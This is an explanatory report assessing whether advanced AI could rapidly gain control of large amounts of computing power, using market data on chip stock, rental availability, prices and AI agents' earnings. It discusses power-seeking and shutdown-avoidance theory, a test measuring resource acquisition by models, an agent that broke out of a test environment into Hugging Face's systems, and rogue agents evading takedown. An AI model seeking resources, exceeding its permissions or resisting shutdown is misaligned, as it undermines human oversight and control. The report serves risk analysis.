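# Could advanced AI rapidly acquire large amounts of computing power, and what would limit it?

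## The question and the argument in steps

Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips, mostly in large data centers. The processing capacity of these chips is usually called *compute*. With more compute, an AI system can work faster, run more copies of itself at once or train a new model. If the copies run on machines that somebody else manages, its developer will find the system harder to switch off. People who study the risks of AI have therefore asked for nearly two decades whether a capable system might gather compute for its own ends. It could try to rent chips, buy them, use an employer's machines or break into a stranger's. Whether it would succeed depends heavily on how much compute it seeks, how quickly, and who, if anyone, backs it.

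### Compute and who controls it

Training produces a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. *Inference* is running that model. It requires the full set of weights and suitable chips, so an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence) that acquired a lot of hardware still couldn't run itself there without its weights.

AI chips differ widely in speed, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts them into a common unit, the *H100-equivalent* or H100e, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on chip specifications, so actual performance can differ. Rental prices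 are quoted per *GPU-hour*, the use of one AI chip for one hour. A server with eight chips running all day supplies 192 GPU-hours.

The question is whether AI could rapidly gain control of large amounts of computing power, which is different from owning, renting or using it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center of about 300,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A Claude model that serves customers from Colossus 1 uses the chips but does not control them in the sense meant here, because people at Anthropic decide what runs there and can stop it. A company can also lack control over hardware that runs its own models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* excludes that hardware from OpenAI's total because OpenAI neither procures nor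 controls it. An AI system may therefore already be running on a million H100e without controlling any of them.

### A scale for "large" and "rapidly"

Three amounts of computing power serve as reference points. The shares below are based on Epoch AI's estimate that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

| Amount | Equivalent in eight-chip H100 servers | Share of compute sold by end of 2025 | GPU-hours in one year |
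|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100e | 1 | 0.00004% | about 70,000 |
| 10,000 H100e | 1,250 | 0.05% | about 88 million |
| 1 million H100e | 125,000 | 5% | about 8.8 billion |

Here, "large" means 10,000 H100e or more. Of the amounts considered here, only a million H100e comes anywhere near "much of the world's AI compute", and its share is shrinking. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and if it tripled again in 2026, a million H100e would now be less than 2% of it.

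This report divides speed into weeks (under two months), months (up to a year) and years, and uses "rapidly" to mean within a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which has one of the largest budgets in the industry, grew from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a fourfold increase each year. At that rate, going from 10,000 H100e to a million would take a little over three years. A small customer can grow much faster in proportion, since a second server doubles its compute. But an AI system that went from 10,000 to a million in six months would have to multiply its compute a hundredfold in a quarter of the time OpenAI took to grow seventeenfold.

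### Why an AI system might seek compute

An AI system can have a reason to acquire chips even if nobody built in a desire for them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that acquiring resources is one of these drives. His later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has reason to get both. It also has reason to get them quickly, because resources acquired early are useful for longer and taking them first keeps them from others.

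Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its best-known form, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that some intermediate goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Extra compute, for instance, would let a system run faster and for longer. Even an agent with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check its count repeatedly, as long as it lost nothing by doing so and had no better use for the effort. The argument depends heavily on that condition. Bostrom noted that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may find the effort not worthwhile, and that competitors may already have taken what is available. AI chips are expensive and some of the richest companies in the world are competing for them, so the present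 market is a poor match for the cases where resources are easiest to acquire.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the greatest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and R is the reward for being in *s* now. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well later under whichever reward function the agent turns out to have. The theorem shows that a state which leaves more options open has at least as much power under most reward functions, where "most" is defined by counting the ways of shuffling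 rewards among states. Shutdown leaves the agent in a single state forever, so most reward functions favor avoiding it. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The main objection is that agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He also objects to the counting in the theorem. The values of someone who would help an old lady across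 the street could be reshuffled in any number of ways that favor robbing her, but that does not make the person likely to have ended up with such values, and training does not set a system's goals by reshuffling either.

This is a strong objection to using the theorem to make forecasts. It does not show that training removes the tendency to seek power, and there is some reason to think training could strengthen it. Richard Ngo and colleagues point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that seeking power often leads to results that training rewards. If developers penalize the cases they notice, they may end up rewarding power-seeking that is harder to detect.

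Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He asks what an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals should expect it to choose, and proves that, under some natural definitions of power, the agent would more often choose the more powerful position. He suggests the result may extend to all-purpose resources such as compute, money and energy, though he calls that link more tenuous. But he also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict such an agent's choices. Real choices involve trade-offs, and which option gives "more power" can depend on the agent's goals. The prediction is firm mainly when near-absolute power is within reach. Even 10,000 H100e would fall far short of that, and an agent acting without permission would have to weigh the benefit of each new machine against the added risk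 of detection.

Tests of current models suggest a weak tendency to seek power. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave models system administration tasks and used another language model to judge their behavior in several categories, including resource acquisition. The judge found power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks on average. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these positive findings and disagreed with 11. The behavior was easy to detect when the researchers explicitly directed models toward such goals, so the low rate does not seem to be merely a result of the test missing it. But agents carry out a very large number of tasks, so even a low rate per task could produce many cases.

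All of this concerns systems that seek compute without being asked. A person can also tell an agent to acquire more compute, in which case the dispute over instrumental convergence hardly matters.

### The argument as seven premises

For an AI system to acquire a large amount of compute rapidly, and for this to be of consequence, seven things have to be true:

1. The system seeks more compute.
2. It can pay for the compute or get in some other way.
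3. Sellers or owners let it, whether knowingly or because they fail to notice.
4. Enough compute is available in the time.
5. The hardware can run what the system needs to run.
6. The system can keep the hardware, despite the efforts of providers, owners or authorities to terminate its running copies (a *takedown*).
7. The amount is enough to matter.

A limit on any premise limits the conclusion. Suppose an agent has enough money for 50,000 H100e, but the sellers it can find will provide only 2,000. It gets 2,000, and more money won't help unless the sellers agree to provide more. Similarly, a low probability for one premise limits the probability of the conclusion. If each of the seven premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all seven are true is about 21%. If six have a 95% chance and one has a 10% chance, it is about 7%. These numbers are only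 illustrative, but a single well-supported obstacle can lower the conclusion's probability more than mild doubts about every premise.

The probabilities of the premises can't simply be multiplied, for two reasons. First, an AI could get computing power by separate routes: renting it, buying it, using an employer's machines or breaking in. A seller's check on new customers would not stop a break-in. Second, the premises have to be judged for a particular amount and speed. The premise "Sellers let it" may hold for one server this week but not for a million H100e this year, and a server that is easy to get may fail the last premise because it is too small to matter.

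An agent that earns enough to pay for computing power may still be unable to keep it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent self-funding once its expected revenue at least covers its running costs, including inference, servers, outside tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. Such an agent would still depend on a particular host, or on an account tied to somebody's identity. If that instance is shut down, the agent may stop running, however much money it has.

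### Three kinds of actor

How hard each premise is to satisfy depends on whose behalf the system acts on.

A *rogue agent* acts against the intentions of its developer and operator, and no human controls it. Every premise is hardest to satisfy for this kind of actor, because the motive must come from the system itself, it has to find money or gain unauthorized access to computing power, and anyone who discovers it has a reason to shut it down. Most of the debate over instrumental convergence concerns rogue agents.

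An agent with *delegated authority* has permission from a person or company to spend money or use machines on their behalf. Its instructions may include getting more compute, and it can draw on its principal's bank account, contracts and reputation. It is limited by its budget and by how closely people monitor it. If it oversteps its authority, it becomes harder to distinguish from a rogue agent. For example, an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online host for AI models, while pursuing its assigned benchmark. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes this as unauthorized resource acquisition, though an expert who spoke to Scientific American rejected the idea that the agent had run amok.

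The remaining case is an AI *backed by a company or state*, which acquires the hardware openly and lets the system run on it. The amounts are clearly achievable, since OpenAI passed a million H100e in 2025, but it is doubtful whether the AI would control the hardware. A company that buys chips for its model can still put them to other work the next day. The AI would control them only if the people in charge let it decide what runs there or lost the practical ability to overrule it, and purchase records would not show either change.

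## How much AI compute exists, who owns it and how much can be rented

An AI system can only acquire compute that exists and that its owner will sell or rent out. The world had a great deal of AI compute at the end of 2025, but a few companies owned most of it and were using it themselves or had promised it to large customers. Much less is therefore available to a new buyer or renter than the total suggests.

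### The stock and its owners

Nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates it from the revenue that Nvidia and other chip vendors report. It divides that revenue by estimates of the average chip price and converts the resulting number of chips into H100e, which gives about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Not all of these were running by then, because vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips must still be installed in a data center. Epoch AI therefore assumes a delay between sale and use. With a delay of one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and with two quarters, about 12 million. Sales were growing so fast that each quarter of delay lowers the estimate by about 4 million H100e, more than twice the amount OpenAI uses.

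Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as the *hyperscalers*, own most of this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share was 71% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was about two-thirds, so the figure could easily be a few points off. The 71% estimate rests partly on Nvidia's disclosures to investors about its largest customers, who brought in a little over half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the companies, then checks the result against their spending on equipment. It estimates that the hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia compute. Their share of all compute is higher because Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which Epoch AI credits entirely to them. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total.

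Most of the companies a small customer would approach are *neoclouds*, smaller firms whose main business is renting out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, had about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips it had bought but not yet installed. A third-party estimate that CoreWeave cites puts CoreWeave ahead of the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for computing power, renting every chip those 15 companies own would give a customer less than a million H100e.

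Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia hardware equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, mostly through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. This is the closest precedent for acquiring compute on a large scale against the authorities' wishes. But it took two years, and established businesses handled the goods, so it is better evidence of what an AI with human backers could do than of what a rogue agent could do.

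### Who uses it

Most leading AI developers rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers was using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The estimates are based on developers' disclosures of electrical power where available, and otherwise on financial filings, analysts' figures and studies of individual data centers.

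| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together account for about 3.5 million H100e, which is 22% to 30% of the running stock, depending on whether the stock was 16 or 12 million. This agrees with Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of 20% to 30%. All five developers together account for about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51%.

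So roughly half of the world's AI compute, and perhaps more, was being used for things other than frontier AI. Meta and Google use large numbers of chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Other companies run models whose weights anyone can download, or build systems for video, biology and robotics. A newcomer who wanted these chips would have to outbid their current users or wait for them to finish.

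### Why so little is open to a newcomer

Some owners don't rent out their chips. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists it as having no cloud division. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, but Google also uses that half to serve its own Gemini models to companies.

Owners who do rent out compute prefer long contracts. *The Great GPU Shortage* describes the market in spring 2026. Its publisher, SemiAnalysis, is a research firm that also helps AI labs find chips to rent, so it has inside knowledge of the market and some stake in it. AI labs dominate the contracts of four to five years, which cover 50 or 100 megawatts at a time (about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips). Smaller labs and AI companies typically sign for one to three years. Capacity rented by the hour,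 or for less than three months, is often whatever the provider has left over.

SemiAnalysis gives no percentage for this short-term market, but it reports that contracts of six months or more make up most of the trade. If, purely for illustration, 1% of the running stock were free for short-term rental at a given moment, that would be 120,000 to 160,000 H100e spread over many sellers. A customer looking for 10,000 would need about 6% to 8% of that supply, and a customer looking for a million could not rent that many at any price.

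Large customers also get new capacity first. In spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, they had already booked everything due to come online before August or September. AI labs were also renewing the leases on their older H100 chips, which kept those chips off the market. Sellers have good reason to favor large customers, because a neocloud can borrow against a five-year contract with a tenant that lenders trust. Sometimes a hyperscaler, whose credit is better still, signs the lease and passes the compute on to an AI lab. An unknown customer offering the same hourly rate is worth less to the neocloud, because no bank will lend against that customer's contract.

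### Prices

In mid-October 2026, customers were paying neoclouds $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised rate across 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A new customer would probably pay closer to the advertised rate.

Prices for newer chips are less certain. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reports that Nvidia's B300 rented for $7.19 an hour on November 24, according to the startup Liquid Compute's index. Four days later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $10.85 for the same chip, about 50% more. Epoch AI's figures for one large data center in Texas imply that a chip of this generation, Nvidia's Blackwell, counts as about 2.5 H100e. On that basis, the B300 rents for between $2.90 and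 $4.30 per H100e-hour, so a unit of computing power costs about the same on the newest chips as on the H100, or somewhat more.

The table uses a round $3 per H100e-hour. The last column assumes the customer pays a quarter of the price in advance, which is the assumption SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* makes for contracts of three months or longer.

| Amount | Rent for one year | Paid in advance |
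|---|---|---|
| 8 H100e | $210,000 | $53,000 |
| 10,000 H100e | $263 million | $66 million |
| 1 million H100e | $26 billion | $6.6 billion |

The median on-demand price of renting chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. Part of that rise may reflect a different mix of chips, since each median covers whatever providers listed that month. But Liquid Compute's index, which follows a single chip, shows the price of the B300 rising from $4.55 to $7.19 in a year.

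### From shortage to surplus in 2026

How much compute a newcomer can rent also varies from month to month. From February to April 2026, SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out. When it looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left.

By late November there was a sudden excess of supply, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. One cause was a new US rule requiring data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get a license to buy advanced American chips if they supply a lot of computing power to Chinese customers. Stan reports that data centers across Asia began offering American customers the capacity they had meant for Chinese ones. Some AI startups had also rented more than they needed and were quietly reselling it, according to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU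 Power* (Faisal, 2026), and the price of some long leases had fallen by 30% to 40% within a few weeks.

It is unclear how far this surplus extends. Faisal adds that several published price indexes stayed fairly steady through the same weeks, although their data come mostly from neoclouds and leave out much of what hyperscalers rent. The surplus may also consist mainly of small or loosely connected groups of chips. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports Elon Musk's view that prices are falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs whose chips lack fast links, while fast-linked clusters of 1,024 or more GPUs remain scarce even at a premium. Musk's company rents out large clusters, so he gains if customers believe they are scarce. If he is right, it is now easier to find chips for running many separate copies of a model than for training a large new one.

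### Anthropic's lease of Colossus

A company can get large amounts of compute quickly when the data center is already running. In 2026, Anthropic made a deal for all of Colossus 1 and part of the neighboring Colossus 2, and Epoch AI reports that the deal's price is up to $15 billion a year.

The 300,000 H100e in Colossus 1 supply about 2.6 billion H100e-hours a year (300,000 × 8,760 hours). If the $15 billion paid only for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100e-hour. The actual price is lower, because the money also covers chips in Colossus 2. If Anthropic got another 300,000 H100e there, the price would be about $2.85, close to the ordinary market rate. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium, but there isn't enough published data to tell whether it did.

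The deal gave Anthropic the use of thirty times the 10,000 H100e that count as "large" here, without waiting for new chips or buildings. Construction time therefore does not always limit how quickly a buyer can get compute, but few buyers could make a deal like this. Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year by the end of March, and the lease still cost more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025. The deal also required an owner with an entire data center to rent out. xAI had built Colossus 1 for its own models and then chose to lease it.

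A lease of this size can shrink within months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, writes that Anthropic has been returning chips and that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. SpaceX needs new tenants for any chips Anthropic returned. But Faisal reports that Anthropic recently took on surplus SpaceX capacity, presumably at a steep discount, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic now rents more from SpaceX or less.

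### What a buyer without a reputation could get

Money and supply are hardly obstacles to renting a single server, provided the customer passes any identity checks the seller makes. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises hourly GPU rentals that are ready in about 90 seconds and whole physical servers that are ready in one to three days. Eight H100s cost roughly $24 an hour at late November prices.

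Ten thousand H100e is about 4,000 Blackwell chips, a sixth of the smallest long-term deal that SemiAnalysis describes, and an ordinary order for a mid-sized AI company. An unknown buyer would find it harder to get, because sellers negotiate these contracts one at a time and the buyer would have to pay tens of millions of dollars upfront. In March 2026, such a buyer would probably have got nothing for months. In December, when startups and Asian data centers were looking for someone to take over their capacity, a buyer with the money and a credible company behind it could plausibly have got 10,000 H100e within months, though getting it within weeks would have required luck. These estimates are judgments based on market reports, since nobody seems to have published a test in which an unknown buyer tried to rent this much compute.

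A newcomer could not obtain a million H100e. That is more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025, when only three or four AI developers were using that much.

### Why more money cannot quickly produce more

A buyer who can't find enough existing compute could pay for more to be built, but building it involves several stages, and each takes time.

The first limit is chip production. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis pointed to shortages of memory and of the most advanced wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) adds packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit. These shortages persisted in late November, even as rental prices fell. Stan, citing supply chain sources, reports that new orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive for B300s and 14 to 26 weeks for GB300s. Chips ordered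 today would probably not be running by summer.

The chips then need a building with enough electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. At the data center in Abilene, Texas, each megawatt of power for computing equipment supports about 860 H100e, so a million H100e would need around 1.2 gigawatts, before cooling and other overheads. Installation is the one stage that has clearly become faster. CoreWeave took about three months to go from delivery to first revenue in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 79,000 GPUs waiting for power at the end of 2025.

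CoreWeave told investors that it would spend $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026 and double its capacity from 850 megawatts to about 1,700. The added capacity would hold about 730,000 H100e at the Abilene ratio, and rather more with newer chips. CoreWeave already had sites, suppliers, lenders and customers, whereas a newcomer with the same $30 billion would first have to find a site.

A buyer who bids more can get compute sooner, but mostly by delaying other buyers. Epoch AI estimated that the industry was on course to spend close to $1 trillion in 2026, so an extra $10 billion would add only about 1%. High prices can also limit supply temporarily. Early in 2026, memory became much more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. SemiAnalysis found that some data center operators responded by delaying or abandoning projects.

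### A growing stock

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected growth of about the same size in 2026. A small buyer cares about the number of chips on offer, which can grow even if the largest customers take a bigger share every year.

Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles to 40% in two and a half years. By then the total has grown almost sixteenfold, and the compute left for everyone else has grown more than tenfold. If the short-term rental market grew as fast as that remainder, an order for 10,000 H100e would be as ordinary as one for 1,000 is today. Small buyers also benefit from falling prices for older chips. In Sarı's data, the median price of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour over the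 two years in which the newest chips became much more expensive.

Growth at this rate may not last. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits and may not keep rising quickly after 2026. The short-term market can also sell out while the total stock is growing at record speed, as it did this spring. Still, a fixed amount of compute will probably become easier for a small buyer to get, even as it shrinks as a share of the total.

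## Whether an AI system could earn enough to pay for compute

At $3 per H100-hour, a server with eight H100s costs about $17,500 a month to rent. A rogue agent has no employer to pay that bill, so unless it steals, it has to earn that much every month. AI systems can already do a good deal of work that people pay for, but finding customers has proved much harder for them.

### The break-even condition

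*Self-Sovereign Agent* expresses the requirement as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week, and the costs are for the same period.

How hard it is for an AI agent to cover its compute costs depends on how it gets its inference. Many agents pay a company for each *token*, or fragment of text, that a model reads or writes. This can be cheap. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a cost of about a dollar an hour for MiniMax's M2.5 model in some configurations. But an agent that buys tokens controls no chips, and the company can close its account. An agent that runs its own copy of a model has to pay for a server instead, which costs $24 an hour for eight H100s even when the agent has no work.

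Failed attempts can easily become an AI agent's largest cost. If each attempt costs $50 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $500 on average. An agent with a low success rate can therefore lose money even on work that pays several times the cost of one attempt.

### How much compute a sum of money rents

At $3 per H100-hour, $1 million rents 38 H100s for a year and $1 billion rents about 38,000. Prices vary by seller. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, cites a market median of about $3.39, at which $1 billion rents 34,000. Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity bought in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), so $1 billion rents only 19,000 there.

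Ordinary earnings look small compared with the price of large amounts of compute. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions an agent that, according to its builder, published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That would pay for about eight hours on one eight-chip server.

### Freelance projects

The best evidence on whether AI can do paid work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median price of a project was $200 and the mean was $633. Each agent received the brief and input files, and three human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

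In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, the best score was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better test conditions account for some of this rise. The first agents had an hour for each project (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). By July, agents had up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. Still, a sixteenfold increase in just over a year is very fast, and forecasts that rely on last year's scores are badly out of date.

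In July the Center for AI Safety limited Fable 5 to $150 of spending per project. With a 15.8% success rate and an average price of $633, an attempt would have earned roughly $100 on average, so an agent that spent the full $150 each time would have lost money. At Fable 5.2's success rate, an attempt would earn about $261 on average.

That comparison may overstate the profit, because the projects AI completes may pay less than average. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, or $1,720 out of $143,991. If the projects Fable 5.2 completed paid below average by the same proportion, it would earn about $125 per attempt. It probably earns between $125 and $261, because an agent that completes more of the projects has to complete more of the expensive ones too. Fable 5.2 may also have spent more or less than $150 per attempt. On this kind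 of work, the best agents are probably near break-even and may well have passed it, provided that someone else finds the clients.

### Why a finished task is not a profit

The index tests agents only on jobs that a client has already specified. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, and Brand and Burnham point out that the agent works from a single fixed prompt, without the usual back-and-forth about what the client wants. A real freelancer also has to advertise, agree a price, make changes and sometimes chase payment.

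Renting one server for a month costs about as much as 28 average projects pay. With a 41% success rate, an agent would need about 67 clients a month to sell 28 acceptable pieces of work, and the other 39 clients would get unacceptable work. The agent would also have trouble predicting which clients those would be. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted two to three times as many of the newer models' projects as people did.

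Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers with experience on the platform Upwork, who had earned an average of $23,364 each there over 89 jobs, enough to rent one server for 41 days. A server can run many copies of a model at once and could produce far more than one person, but every extra copy also needs clients. The combined pay for all the projects in the index would rent one server for about eight months.

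AI models that score well on office work can still fail to earn money. Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026 the best model matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, a test that covers 44 occupations. Seven months later, a group of leading models tried to make money on their own and earned nothing.

### Agents running real businesses

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which the startup gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they spent about $2,800 on inference and $360 on other purchases. Inference came to about $400 per model, so the average model would have run out of money before the end if it had paid for its own inference. Almost every model also chose to sleep for most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

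An agent that takes over an existing business doesn't necessarily do better. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent spent 24 hours trying to grow an iPhone app with 61 users. It made several reasonable changes to the code but spent much of the day looking for a way to reach new customers. It gained five users and no new revenue, and Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447.

The most recent test used stronger models. Andon Labs, which studies AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, gave three models five businesses each and $1,000 per business. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to offer something a customer couldn't get from a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The businesses opened on November 30, 2026. All 15 lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

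| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first despite making no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and an agent that did nothing would have ranked higher.

Seventy-seven hours is a very short time to judge a business, and most human founders would also have lost money by then, but longer trials have gone badly too. Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 and put Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of it with a budget of $21,000. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. That spending included setup costs and 3,000 rubber gloves. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running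 a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November, long after setup, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, Mona's token bill was at least as large as the café's revenue. A San Francisco shop run by another Andon Labs agent had lost $13,000 by April, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is more positive about the company's first experiment, an AI-run vending machine in an office. He told Fortune (2026) that he doubts humans could now do much better. Simulations partly support him. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year with an average of about $15,500. The simulation includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. But it also supplies customers,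 which agents have found hardest to get in real businesses. The $15,500 is also less than one month's rent on an eight-chip server.

An AI system could trade without finding customers, since anyone with an account can buy and sell. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites several studies of trading agents but gives no evidence that any of the agents earned a steady profit. It also mentions Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, which the BBC described in 2025 as a crypto millionaire. This is the clearest case of an AI system associated with a large sum of money, but a million dollars rents only 38 H100s for a year. Most agents of this kind also depend on issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and that income can vanish when a platform changes its rules.

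### Growth by reinvestment

Suppose an agent does get past break-even. If each server earns *r* a month and costs *c* a month, including all the costs in the inequality above, then the revenue from one server pays for *r/c* servers the next month. An agent that reinvests everything multiplies its servers by *r/c* every month. Starting from *N₀* servers, it reaches *N* after

t = ln(N/N₀) / ln(r/c)

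months. The table starts from one eight-chip server.

| r/c | Months to 10,000 H100s | Months to 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75 | 123 |
| 1.2 | 39 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 29 |
| 2 | 10 | 17 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 |

With a 20% margin over costs, which would be very good for most businesses, the agent would take more than five years to grow from one server to a million chips. To reach 10,000 chips within a year, it would need an *r/c* of about 1.8 every month, and to reach a million in that time it would need about 2.7.

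The model's weakest assumption is that the hundredth server earns as much as the first. An agent that starts with the best-paid work available has to take worse-paid work as it grows, or cut its prices to attract more clients. Suppose *r/c* starts at 2 and revenue per server falls by 10% each time the number of servers doubles. Growth then stops at about 96 servers, or fewer than 800 chips. For the agent to reach 10,000 chips, revenue per server would have to fall by less than about 6.5% per doubling, and for it to reach a million, by less than about 4%.

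Constant returns would also require an enormous number of customers. With a million H100s and *r/c* at 1.2, the agent would take in about $32 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in March 2026. An AI system might conceivably build a business that large, but it could hardly do so by taking odd jobs without attracting attention.

Supply would also limit growth. At *r/c* = 2, the agent would have about 130,000 chips after 14 months and would need another 130,000 the following month, which is about as many as the whole short-term market would hold if 1% of the world's running stock were free. Its own orders would push up rental prices long before then, raising *c* and slowing growth.

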